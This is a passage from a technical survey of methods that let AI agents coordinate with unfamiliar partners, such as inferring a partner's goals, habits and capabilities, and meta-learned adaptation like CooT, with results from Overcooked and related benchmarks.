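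3. Once the partner has acted, multiply each task's weight by $e^{-\gamma_t\ell}$. Here $\ell$ is the probability that the task's prediction gave to actions the partner did not take, and $\gamma_t$ sets the speed of learning.

Over $n$ rounds, the expected number of wrong predictions exceeds that of the best single task on the list by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln|\mathcal{T}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of tasks. For 100 rounds, this comes to about 6 with two tasks and 19 with 1,000, so a long list costs little. The bound treats the history of play as fixed, however, although the partner is responding to the ego agent. Melo and Sardinha therefore also developed a version that takes this influence into account when it plans.

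In simulations of the purchasing example, the ego agent coordinated with its partner after a few rounds but could not tell for certain which program it had replaced. If the ego agent buys a panel from supplier B, the partner's best response in both tasks is to buy a motherboard from supplier B, even though the company makes $6 if each program is doing the job it is good at and $4 if not.

In *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that the agent can see its partner's actions. In two pursuit games and Overcooked, their agent identified the task from a large library and finished it nearly as quickly as possible. A follow-up, *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), reports success on 70 decision problems from 11 domains.

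### Inferring the current subtask

Even when everyone knows the recipe, a cook has to guess which step the other cook is working on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, applied inverse planning to this problem with an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation. The agent considers every way of allocating the cooks to the subtasks that are currently possible. With two cooks and two subtasks there are four allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same thing. The posterior for allocation $m$ is

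$$\Pr(m\mid H^t)\;\propto\;P(m)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\prod_i P(a^i_\tau\mid s_\tau,m_i)$$

where $m_i$ is the subtask of cook $i$ and the last term is the noisy rationality formula. The prior $P(m)$ favours subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly, and the agent resets it whenever a subtask is completed or becomes possible. The agent acts on the most probable allocation. If the cooks have different subtasks, it predicts its partner's movements and plans around them. If they share one, it plans for both cooks and carries out its own part.

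One action can fit several task allocations. In one scene, a cook moves to put a tomato on the counter, perhaps to get it onto a plate or to be free to chop lettuce. A few steps later, the first explanation is clearly more probable. Wang and colleagues showed six scenes to 45 people and asked them what each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs matched their answers more closely than four simpler agents' beliefs did, but the participants never played with the agent.

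One of the simpler agents started with the same beliefs as the Bayesian Delegation agent but never updated them from the other cook's behaviour, so it is a fair example of a fixed policy. Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of this agent averaged 37.6 steps and pairs of Bayesian Delegation agents averaged 35.3. The gap was wider in teams of three, at 41.3 steps against 34.5. When each played with the same three other kinds of program, the fixed agent averaged 53.9 steps and the Bayesian Delegation agent averaged 51.5.

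Good starting beliefs mattered more than updating. An agent that updated its beliefs but initially treated all allocations as equally likely took 50.4 steps in self-play. Updating was most useful in a kitchen divided by a counter, where the cooks could assemble a salad in three orders and neither could finish it alone. Agents that did not learn could settle on the same order only by luck.

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports a trial with 66 human participants. Teams with an agent that predicts its partner's intention earned 476.0 points on average, compared with 355.7 and 370.4 for teams with two other trained agents, and 48 participants ranked that agent first. The trial compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from predicting intentions.

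### Inferring how a person wants the job done

People who share a goal may still want to reach it in different ways. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, had a robot learn such preferences from demonstrations. A type here describes what the person wants the robot to do. The method has four steps:

1. Record people doing the task, including the actions they would like the robot to take.
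2. Sort the recordings into clusters according to which actions tend to follow which. Each cluster becomes a type.
3. For each type, find a reward function that explains the recordings. This is inverse reinforcement learning.
4. Compute a robot policy that depends on the state of the task and on the probability of each type.

The last step models the task as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which the robot can observe the task's progress but not which type of person it is working with. This kind of planning accounts for what the robot will learn later, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's recursion does not.

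In one task, a person placed screws and the robot drilled them. Eighteen people first swapped roles with the robot to show how they wanted the drilling done. The algorithm found a "safe" type, who wanted every screw in place before drilling began, and an "efficient" type, who wanted each screw drilled straight away. When Nikolaidis and colleagues classified each person using types learned from the others' data, the result matched an expert's label 96.5% of the time.

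*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Shah, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial in which a robot held a box while a person refinished the box's surface. The analysis covers 30 people, who each worked with a robot that used learned rewards, one that used rewards written by an expert, and one that they directed with spoken commands. They agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used learned rewards than when they gave the commands (p < 0.01). They also found the robot with learned rewards more responsive than the one with the expert's rewards.

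The job took an average of 102.8 seconds when the robot used learned rewards, 107.4 when it followed spoken commands, and 111.4 when it used the expert's rewards, but these differences were not statistically significant. Inference saved time in some positions where people struggled to work out the right commands, but commands were quicker where a few simple movements were enough. Some participants also preferred to stay in control.

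The experimenters partly assigned the preferences by telling participants where to stand and which side of the box to work on. Both automatic robots inferred the person's type, so the trial cannot show whether inference beats a fixed policy.

### Waiting, probing and asking

An agent that cannot tell which of two goals its partner has can wait for the partner to do something more informative. In a demonstration by Nikolaidis and colleagues, a person who was about to refinish a box first moved to the right. The robot's belief shifted towards the right side, but the robot kept still. The person then walked to the left, and the robot moved the box only when it was fairly sure. Waiting takes time, and it helps only if people with different goals will soon act differently.

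Sometimes different types of partner will keep acting the same way unless the agent does something unusual, as with the stubborn and flexible cooks. In the purchasing example, suppose the ego agent has been buying panels from supplier B, and its partner responds to the average of the ego agent's last two purchases. The ego agent can test its partner by buying a motherboard from supplier B once. A partner that is better at building computers will keep buying motherboards, because they now give it an average payoff of −$6.50, compared with −$7.50 for panels. A partner that is better at building monitors will switch to panels, because these figures are reversed for it.

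The test loses the company $19 in the round when it is run, because two motherboards don't make a package. If the partner responds by switching to panels, the next round is spoiled too. In return, the company gains at most $2 a round, and only if the programs turn out to be doing the wrong jobs. If the two tasks are equally likely, the test pays off only when about 40 rounds or more remain.

Asking may be cheaper. Suppose that helping with the right soup earns 10 points and helping with the wrong one earns nothing, and that a question costs $c$ points and always gets a correct answer. If the more likely soup has probability $p$, guessing earns $10p$ on average and asking earns $10-c$. The agent should therefore ask when

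$$c<10(1-p)$$

When the two soups are equally likely, any question with a penalty of less than 5 points is worth asking. Once the partner has fetched an onion and $p$ is 0.88, the limit drops to 1.2 points.

### Habits and repeated mistakes

Noisy rationality treats each mistake as independent, but people often repeat the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the agent already knows that the person just wants to get to work, noisy rationality still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because its probabilities depend only on the goal and the current state, not on past choices.

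When the goal is unknown, the same flaw can make the agent infer the wrong one. Suppose a cook wants onion soup but keeps picking up tomatoes because someone has swapped the onion and tomato boxes. In the earlier example with $\beta=1$, each tomato multiplies the odds in favour of tomato soup by 7.4, so after three tomatoes the odds are about 400 to 1, because the agent counts one mistake as three independent pieces of evidence. Lerner's proposal to let $\beta$ vary with the state allows for people who are careless in some situations, but if $\beta$ depends only on the state, the agent still ignores what this person did there last time when predicting what they will do next.

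Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the formula to whole policies:

$$p(\pi)\;\propto\;e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. This is the Boltzmann Policy Distribution, and it serves as the agent's prior over human policies. Policies with higher returns are still more probable, but each policy links what a person does on one occasion to what they do on the next. After four days on route A, the policies that favour route A have gained most of the probability, and the agent predicts route A.

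Overcooked has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution in three steps:

1. Train a network that takes the state and a random vector $z$ as input and gives the probability of each action. Each value of $z$ defines one policy, and training favours policies that earn high returns and differ from one another.
2. Generate thousands of games by drawing a new $z$ for each.
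3. Train a transformer on these games to predict the next action from everything that has happened so far.

The Boltzmann Policy Distribution can be built without recordings of people, but the designer has to know the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan tested its predictions on the human games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in three kitchens. Noisy rationality predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human games, and it adjusted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

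Better prediction did not clearly lead to better adaptation. Laidlaw and Dragan trained ego agents with simulated partners drawn from each model, then tested them with a clone in place of human partners. In all three kitchens, agents trained with the new distribution outscored those trained with noisy rationality. But agents with a memory of the partner's past actions did about as well as those without one. The improvement therefore seems to have come from training with more realistic partners, although Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train.

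### Inferring what a partner can do

A person who leaves a bulky object for the robot may be following a plan, or may be unable to carry it. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as chopping or handling plates. If the partner lacks a capability, any action that requires it has no effect. After each task, the agent updates its estimate:

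1. Draw 500 possible sets of capabilities at random.
2. For each set, plan how the team would do the task if the partner had exactly those capabilities.
3. Keep the sets whose plans closely resemble what the team really did.
4. Credit the partner with a capability if more than half of the sets kept so far include it, and plan the next task on that basis.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. At first, the partner had to correct about 75% of the actions. This fell to below 30% with a highly capable partner and below 5% with a much less capable one.

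A version of Overcooked with ten capabilities was harder. After five tasks, the agent still misjudged 18% to 20% of the capabilities. It gave its partner fewer jobs the partner could not do, but two of the three kinds of simulated partner corrected it about as often as before. Several plans were equally good in these kitchens, and an agent can know what a partner can do without knowing which of these plans the partner will follow.

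Tisnikar and colleagues also collected 225 games from 15 people, who played under the same restrictions as the simulated partners. The original method seldom learned anything from these games, because people rarely did what the planner predicted. A revised version makes up to 50 different plans for each set of capabilities and keeps the set if any of those plans fits. This reduced the share of wrong capabilities from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39 and from 0.46 to 0.27 under the three kinds of restriction.

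These results are still weak. Under the first and third restrictions, people lacked three of the ten capabilities, so an agent that assumed everyone could do everything would have scored 0.30. The agent that played with these people followed a fixed policy, and the estimates were made afterwards from the recordings.

### When goals only partly overlap

An agent may also have to decide whether to cooperate at all. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, describe the goals worth pursuing as

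$$\mathcal{G}^*=\mathcal{G}^{\text{ego}}\cap\left(\mathcal{G}^{\text{partner}}\cup\mathcal{G}^{\text{solo}}\right)$$

These are the goals that reward the ego agent and are either shared by the partner or achievable by one agent alone. In one test game, an agent gets 1 point for reaching a suitable corner of a grid together with its partner, or 0.2 points for going to the centre by itself, and it cannot move again afterwards. The corner is the better choice when the probability that the partner will come to the same corner is above 0.2.

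The GRILL method first learns from recordings of other agents how to pursue each goal, since the way to pick an apple is the same for everyone. It then uses reinforcement learning to decide which goal to pursue. A second version, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the partner's actions. In a foraging game with three kinds of fruit, both versions outscored three other methods. Over 90% of the items they tried to collect were worth pursuing, but they still missed some chances to cooperate.

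The ego agent normally received a noisy signal of its partner's goals. When the signal was fairly clear, GRILL-M earned 5.5% more than GRILL. The advantage grew to 95.2% when the signal was very noisy and to 142.6% when there was no signal. Modelling the partner therefore helps most when the agent has no easier way to learn what the partner wants. All the partners in these tests were simulated.

### Preferences or conventions?

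An agent that only infers goals can miss patterns in its partner's behavior. In the left-right game, if the ego agent assumes that its partner sees left and right as equally good, noisy rationality gives each a probability of 0.5, even after the partner has gone left 20 times. The simple copier does better, although it doesn't infer any goal.

The designer could add "likes going left" to the list of possible preferences, but a reward function with an entry for every habit is no longer much simpler than a policy. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that learning a very flexible reward function is equivalent to imitation, so it loses the advantage of needing little data.

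When the task changes, a partner's preferences and capabilities are more useful to know than their habits. A person who likes tomato soup will probably like it in another kitchen too, but a habit of passing plates over the left-hand counter doesn't help predict what they will do in a kitchen without one. Tisnikar and colleagues tested this with simulated partners. Their agent learned from five combinations of kitchen and recipe, then made plans for the other four. Its plans contained more feasible actions than plans that assumed a fully capable partner.

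Explicit beliefs are also easier to inspect. Wang and colleagues note that people can find out why their agent acted as it did by looking up what it believed at the time. A person can correct a robot that believes they want onion soup, but would struggle to correct a value of $z$. The Boltzmann Policy Distribution captures habits that no preference explains. But Laidlaw and Dragan computed it separately for each kitchen, so a value of $z$ that describes someone in one kitchen may not describe them in another.

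## How is an agent trained to adapt to partners it has never met?

A designer who gives an agent a list of partner types or goals must also write a rule for updating the agent's beliefs. Meta-learning replaces both with training. The agent, usually a neural network with a memory, plays with many simulated partners in turn, and training reinforces whatever ways of using the history of play raise the score. Researchers hope the network picks up a general way of learning about a partner that also works with partners outside the training population.

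### What training maximises

The policy takes the history $H^t$ as input, and training looks for

$$\max_{\pi_e}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim\mathcal{P}_{\text{train}}}\;J(\pi_e,\pi_p),\qquad a^e_t\sim\pi_e(\cdot\mid H^t)$$

Each training episode pairs the agent with one partner, drawn from the population $\mathcal{P}_{\text{train}}$, for the whole episode. Fictitious Co-Play maximises much the same average return across partners, so adaptation depends on whether the policy can use the history and whether the partner stays long enough for that to help. An agent whose memory resets after every game can adapt only within a game. To carry what it learns into the next game, it has to train on sequences of several games with the same partner.

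If the agent sees the state and its partner's actions, the best solution has a known form. The agent keeps a posterior $b$ over the partners in the population and plans with

$$V_t(s,b)=\max_{a^e}\sum_k b_k\sum_{a^p}\pi_k(a^p\mid s)\Big[r(s,a^e,a^p)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^e,a^p)\,V_{t+1}(s',b')\Big]$$

Here $V_t$ is the expected return from step $t$ on, $\pi_k$ is the policy of partner $k$, and $b'$ is the posterior after a Bayesian update on the partner's action. This recursion updates the posterior as the agent looks ahead, whereas Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's holds it fixed. An action therefore gains value if it leads to situations where different partners behave differently.

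An ego agent that always brings plates earns 10 points a round with either the stubborn or the flexible cook, or 200 over 20 rounds. If it fetches onions instead, the flexible cook will swap jobs, which earns 15 a round, but the stubborn cook won't. The agent can tell which cook it has after fetching onions for two rounds. If it then plays the best response to that cook, its total over the 20 rounds is 285 with the flexible cook and 180 with the stubborn one, an average of 232.5 if the two are equally common.

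In five-round episodes, the same test averages 45 points and bringing plates earns 50, so the best policy skips the test. It also skips the test in 20-round episodes if only one cook in ten is flexible. The objective doesn't reward identifying the partner, so doing so is worthwhile only if it raises the expected task score, which depends on the episode length and mix of partners that the designer chose for training.

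The network has no explicit posterior, so training has to find a memory that serves the same purpose, and it can easily fail to. For example, an agent that has settled into bringing plates must fetch onions twice in a row before it sees any benefit, because the first time earns nothing. Most of the methods below help training with this problem.

### Fine-tuning on the new partner

The most obvious way to adapt is to keep training after deployment. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured how long this takes in Hanabi. They trained agents with several methods, paired each with unfamiliar partners, and continued training with those partners. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up how far the agent falls short along the way:

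$$\text{regret}=\sum_{i}\Big[J(\text{BR}(\pi_p),\pi_p)-J(\pi_e^{(i)},\pi_p)\Big]$$

where $\pi_e^{(i)}$ is the agent's policy at the $i$-th check. The measure mixes a good start with fast learning. If a best response scores 25, an agent stuck at 15 has the same regret as one that climbs steadily from 5 to 25.

Agents trained by off-belief learning, the method that ignores conventions when reading hints, played well with one another but poorly with self-play agents, and needed millions of samples to adapt to them. Agents trained by independent Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment, adapted just as quickly in most cases. A training method that helps agents play well with new partners at first therefore does not necessarily help them adapt quickly. Nekoei and colleagues point out that none of these agents had practised adapting before the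 test. Adaptation speed depended most on the settings that control the variety of the training data, such as the number of games running in parallel, and those that control the learning steps, such as the learning rate.

Learning from reward is slow here. Suppose a self-play agent in the left-right game goes left 99% of the time and is paired with a partner who always goes right. The agent scores in about one round in 100, and until it first scores, it has no successful choice to learn from, even though the partner's first move already showed that it should go right.

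*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning on a scale that a person might tolerate. An agent trained with Yu and colleagues' hidden-reward method continued learning during 50 short games of Overcooked with each new partner, but its average return across five kitchens rose only from 56.16 to 56.33. In a separate test with nine partners, changing the learning rate did not help much. The best rate averaged 29.9 points, and the highest rate averaged 22.1 because large updates damaged what the agent had already learned.

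### Separating the rules from the conventions

Much of what an agent knows about a kitchen holds with every partner. Soup takes three onions whoever is cooking, and only habits such as which way to walk round the counter vary from person to person. Shih and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore split the policy into a part for the task, which all partners share, and a small part for each partner. In simplified form,

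$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;g_{\text{task}}(a\mid s)\;g_i(a\mid s)$$

where $g_i$ holds the conventions of partner $i$. With a new partner, the agent keeps $g_{\text{task}}$ and learns only a new $g_i$, which should take far less experience than relearning the whole policy.

The product alone doesn't keep conventions out of the shared part, $g_{\text{task}}$, so training adds a penalty whenever $g_{\text{task}}$ differs from the average of the policies for all the training partners. In the left-right game with equal numbers of left-players and right-players, that average gives each side a probability of 0.5, so the preference for a side has to go into $g_i$. But if every training partner walks clockwise, the average policy also favors walking clockwise, and the agent stores that convention in $g_{\text{task}}$ as if it were a rule of the kitchen.

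Freezing most of a network is not enough without such a penalty. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of their agent, its average scores were between 29.1 and 29.6 points, no better than with full fine-tuning. Nothing in the agent's original training had specifically encouraged it to store conventions in that layer.

### Learned partner embeddings

An agent can adapt without changing any weights if it summarises the partner in a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and its policy takes the embedding as an extra input. An encoder network computes the embedding from the interaction so far. During training, a decoder network has to predict the partner's behaviour from the embedding, which forces the embedding to contain information about the partner.

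LIAM, from Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), is for agents that cannot see what their partner sees or does. The encoder receives only the ego agent's own observations and actions. The decoder learns to reconstruct the partner's observation $o^p_t$ and action $a^p_t$, which the designer can record in simulation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|\hat o^p_t-o^p_t\big\|^2-\log q(a^p_t\mid z_t),\qquad z_t=f(o^e_{0:t},a^e_{0:t-1})$$

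Here $z_t$ is the embedding and $\hat o^p_t$ is the reconstruction. After training, the designer discards the decoder, so the deployed agent needs no information from the partner's side.

MeLIBA, from Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), replaces the single embedding with a probability distribution over embeddings. In outline, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid H^t)}\Big[\sum_\tau\log p(a^p_\tau\mid s_\tau,z)\Big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid H^t)\,\big\|\,p(z)\big)$$

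The first term of the training objective rewards embeddings that predict the partner's actions, and the second keeps the distribution over embeddings close to a prior until the evidence justifies moving away from it. One part of the embedding stays the same for a given partner, and another part changes during play.

The distribution helps the policy decide when to explore. A single embedding halfway between "wants onion soup" and "wants tomato soup" could mean that the partner likes both, or that the agent does not know yet. A policy that receives the whole distribution can tell these cases apart and gather more evidence only when the agent is uncertain. MeLIBA is therefore the closer of the two methods to the Bayesian solution, and it replaces the posterior over a list of partners with $q(z\mid H^t)$.

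Both losses reward accurate prediction, even of behavior that has no effect on the return. A partner's pauses after each delivery may be easy to predict but irrelevant, while a rare choice of ingredient determines whether the soup has any value. Wang and colleagues tested a related design by adding an encoder with a reconstruction loss to the hidden-reward agent. Its average return fell from 56.2 to 40.2, and none of seven encoder settings brought a lasting improvement. They suspect that the loss treats all features of past games as equally important and that the embeddings mislead the policy when the partner is new. The result raises doubts about the general approach, but the experiment did not test LIAM or MeLIBA directly.

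### Paying the agent to find out

PACE, a 2024 method by Ma and colleagues, tackles the problem of the untried test directly. During training, a classifier looks at the recent games and guesses which member of the population the partner is. The agent receives a bonus for making that guess easier:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\lambda\,B\big(q(k\mid H^t)\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $k$ is the true partner, $q$ is the probability the classifier gives it, $B$ is an increasing function and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The classifier itself learns by minimising $-\log q(k\mid H^t)$. After deployment there is no bonus, and the policy simply takes the summary of recent games as input.

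With the two cooks, fetching onions still loses points in the first round, but it soon raises the classifier's probability for the true partner from 0.5 to 1. The bonus rewards this test immediately, so training no longer depends on discovering its later benefits by chance. If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the agent will also run the test in a five-round game, where doing so loses 5 points on average.

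The classifier also brings back the problem of a fixed list, because it learns to distinguish only the training partners, and an unfamiliar person is not among them. When Wang and colleagues added PACE's classifier and bonus to their agent with the encoder, the average return fell further, to 36.0. Part of that failure may come from the encoder, which did badly even without the additions.

### What a memory learns without help

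A recurrent network can also learn about its partner without a decoder, classifier or bonus. Mon-Williams and colleagues rewarded theirs only for delivering soup, apart from small rewards for cooking steps early on, then looked for information about the partner in its memory. They compared three versions of the agent. The full version trained with partners of many speeds and could tell them which subtask to do. The second trained with only one partner, and the third trained with the full range of partners but could not assign subtasks.

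Each version then played with 46 partners in five kitchens. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one quantity from a network's internal state, to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's memory. The probes did no better than guessing at the start of an episode. Their accuracy improved as play went on, and improved most for the full version.

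The version that could not assign work had the least information about its partner, less than the one that had trained with a single partner. This fits the objective above, since knowing that a partner is slow at serving soup is of little use to an agent that cannot do much about it. But probes could also recover speeds from the memory of the single-partner agent, which never had any reason to tell partners apart. A memory that keeps track of the kitchen will contain some information about how fast the other cook is working, so a successful probe does not show that the agent uses that information.

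The agent's decisions are better evidence of use. With the full version, partners spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at, and the match was closer than with a network that had no memory or one trained with a single partner. The test included some speeds that had not occurred in training.

Learning about a partner can help even when the agent cannot steer them. Memory and varied training also helped the agents that could not see their partners, although those partners only prepared ingredients, so the agents had no work to reassign. An agent can still do more of the job itself when its partner is unreliable.

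### Reading the record of past games

CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, takes several whole games with the current partner as input and needs no embedding in between. Wang and colleagues train it by imitation:

1. Build 36 pairs of agents, each consisting of a partner and its best response. Most of the partners have hidden rewards, such as a penalty for picking up plates.
2. Record many games by each pair and assemble them into contexts of five games.
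3. For each context, draw a separate situation from the recordings and look up what the pair's best response would do there.
4. Train a transformer to predict that action, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\hat p\,(\hat a\mid s,C)$$

where $C$ is the context, $s$ is the situation and $\hat a$ is the best response's action. Because the situation does not follow on from the context, the network cannot succeed by simply continuing a recording. It has to work out from the context what kind of partner this is. The full dataset has 315,000 such examples for each kitchen.

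The agent starts play with an empty context. After each game, it adds the recording to the context, which keeps only the five most recent games. In the first game, the agent therefore has little information beyond the current situation, and most of the adaptation happens from one game to the next.

A network that minimised this loss perfectly would output

$$\hat p(a\mid s,C)=\sum_k\Pr(k\mid C)\,\pi^{\text{BR}}_k(a\mid s)$$

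which is an average of the best responses, weighted by how probable each training partner is given the context. This differs from the Bayesian solution in one important way. The best responses that CooT copies had trained with one partner each, so they never needed to find out who that partner was. Suppose the agent could ask which soup its partner wants. A best response has no use for the question, and a network that imitates best responses will not learn to ask it, however uncertain it is. With the stubborn and flexible cooks, CooT would be luckier. It would fetch onions about half the time because that is the best response to the flexible cook, and this happens to be the action that tells the two apart.

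Wang and colleagues tested CooT in five kitchens, with 10 unfamiliar partners in four of them and 15 in the fifth. It played 50 consecutive games with each partner. The table compares its average return with that of the hidden-reward agent and that of a clone trained to copy the same best responses using only the current state.

| Kitchen | CooT | Hidden-reward agent | Clone without context |
|---|---|---|---|
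| Coordination Ring | 38.3 | 41.1 | 26.2 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 46.0 | 29.4 | 9.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 28.3 | 21.4 | 10.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 129.5 | 134.0 | 108.8 |
| Bothway Coordination | 101.9 | 55.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 68.8 | 56.2 | 50.8 |

About three quarters of CooT's overall lead over the hidden-reward agent comes from Bothway Coordination. The clone did almost as well as CooT there without any knowledge of its partner, so most of that gain must come from imitating good players. The kitchen with several recipes is stronger evidence of adaptation, because the right action depends on what the partner is cooking, and CooT clearly beat both alternatives there.

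CooT's progress from game to game is more direct evidence. In Coordination Ring, it averaged 29.6 points in the first game and 41.1 over the first ten. In Counter Circuit, it averaged 21.3 and 22.7, so nearly all of its advantage there was present from the start. Wang and colleagues also tested PLASTIC, which chooses among ready-made policies, in Coordination Ring. PLASTIC averaged 19.4 points over the full test, compared with 38.3 for CooT.

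A longer record did not always help. In Coordination Ring, CooT scored 33.9, 34.4, 41.1 and 36.0 with records of one, three, five and seven games, respectively. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop at seven games to outdated information, because the agent's own play has changed since the early games and they no longer show how the partner behaves now. Some of these differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the exact best length is uncertain. When the researchers switched the partner without warning, CooT needed between one and six games to reach its usual score with the new one. After roughly six games, the record no longer contains any games with the old partner.

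Wang and colleagues also cite a theorem about decision-pretrained transformers, the single-agent method that CooT builds on. It implies that the average loss per game over $K$ games shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The argument applies only if evidence keeps accumulating, which cannot happen in a record that never holds more than five games.

In a simplified football game with three attackers, CooT averaged 2.50 goals an episode, compared with 1.97 for the clone and 1.46 for the hidden-reward agent. CooT also had the highest average score in a trial with people.

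### A benchmark with flat learning curves

ICRL4AHT, the benchmark by Jing and colleagues in OvercookedV2, gives a much less encouraging picture of similar methods. One of the two main methods it tests is the decision-pretrained transformer itself, which learns from expert actions much as CooT does. The other, Algorithm Distillation, imitates a learner. For each of 80 training partners, the researchers trained a fresh agent by reinforcement learning and recorded its progress from beginner to expert. The transformer then minimises

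$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\log\pi_e(a^e_t\mid H^t)$$

over these recordings, which span many episodes. To predict the next action well, it has to predict how the learner improves, and the hope is that it will improve in the same way when it meets someone new.

The test partners followed four sets of hand-written rules. The least capable did little without help, while the most capable could complete orders alone. The ego agents played 100 episodes with each partner, in six familiar kitchens and then in two new ones. A third method, an offline version of AMAGO, learned from the same recordings but maximised return directly.

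| Ego agent | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO, offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

These are average returns over all partners. They are close to what random actions earn, and in new kitchens the trained agents did worse. The scores also stayed flat from the first episodes to the last. In one familiar kitchen, Test Time Wide, both transformers did worse than random actions, which earned 0. Algorithm Distillation averaged −7.9 and the decision-pretrained transformer −15.9, because wrong deliveries lose points.

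Much of the score depended on the partner, which the averages do not show. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable partner earned about 40 points whatever the ego agent did, even when that agent acted at random. In the same kitchens, both transformers scored 0 with the two least capable partners. The results do not include the return of a best response to each test partner, so it is hard to tell how many points a well-adapted agent could have gained. The losses in Test Time Wide are easier to interpret because an agent that stood still would have avoided them.

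Jing and colleagues looked for a simple cause but found none. Larger networks brought modest gains but no improvement during play, and a recurrent network did about as well as a transformer. Extending the context from 500 steps to as many as 10,000 helped a little in some settings. Telling the agents what their partner had just done reduced the losses in Test Time Wide, to −3.6 and −11.8, but the scores still did not rise from one episode to the next.

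### Why the two results differ

CooT and ICRL4AHT differ most visibly in how their test partners compared with their training partners. CooT's test partners came from the same procedure as most of its training partners. Both groups had hidden rewards built from one short list of events, such as −20, 0 or 10 points for taking an onion from its box. The test partners were therefore new individuals that varied in the same ways as those training partners. The agents in ICRL4AHT trained only with partners that had learned by reinforcement learning, then were tested with handwritten programs, which chose a different action from the learned partners in more than half of the situations compared.

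Wang and colleagues argue that their test partners were truly unfamiliar. Returns were low when they paired training partners with best responses to the test partners, and vice versa, which shows that memorising a few best responses would not be enough. They also found that the training partners' action probabilities were further from the test partners' (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.331) than a random policy's were (0.298). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random policy gives some probability to every action and so is never very far from any other policy on this measure. With six actions, two policies that always choose one action with certainty and agree in 30% of situations are further apart than either is from random play, even if both are ordinary cooks with slightly different preferences.

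Unfamiliar partners cannot be the whole explanation, though. Jing and colleagues repeated their test with learned partners that the agents had not trained with, which is much closer to CooT's conditions. The agents scored moderately better but still barely improved during play.

The kitchens also differ. CooT's agents could see the entire kitchen, while a cook in ICRL4AHT sees only a 5 × 5 square around itself. The ICRL4AHT cook also starts in a random position and gets a new recipe after each successful delivery. Giving it the partner's actions supplies some of the missing information, but it still cannot see pots and counters outside the square. It also learns little from an action such as "interact" if it cannot see what the partner is interacting with.

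The recordings may matter too. ICRL4AHT kept only the first 100 steps of each 400-step training episode, whereas CooT learned from complete 200-step games. The order of steps also mattered for CooT. Shuffling single steps in its context lowered its score in Coordination Ring from 37.5 to 29.4, but shuffling blocks of 20 steps did not lower it. The original decision-pretrained transformer does not require its context to be in order. This suits tasks where each step is informative on its own better than tasks where the agent must judge a partner by sequences of actions.

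Neither study ran its agents in the other's conditions, so these results don't show how much each difference contributes. CooT shows that a transformer can adapt to new partners of a familiar kind when it can see what they do. Its success with simulated partners is weak evidence that it would adapt to behaviour its designer had not anticipated.

### Distinct skills and explicit beliefs

Two other methods from 2026 add structure to the network instead of relying on it to organise its own memory. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, divide the agent into a recurrent manager, which chooses a skill, and a controller, which carries it out. Left to the task reward alone, such agents tend to end up with several skills that do the same thing, so the manager has nothing to choose between. The controller therefore receives an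 extra reward for making skills distinct:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t+\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{lo}}(\cdot\mid s_t,z)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{lo}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{lo}}(\cdot\mid s_t,z)$ is the controller's policy under skill $z$, and $\pi_{\text{lo}}(\cdot\mid s_t)$ is its average over the skills the manager might choose. Suppose the manager picks each of two skills half the time. If the controller fetches onions with probability 0.9 under one skill and 0.1 under the other, the divergence is 0.37 nats, whereas it would be zero if the controller fetched onions equally often under both.

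The partner does not appear in this reward, so distinct skills are useful only if the manager learns to match them to different people. Ahmad and colleagues expect it to learn this because the training partners already behave consistently while the ego agent is still a beginner, so most of the patterns the manager sees early on come from the partners. The researchers report better results than the rival methods with simulated partners, a model that imitates human players, and real people.

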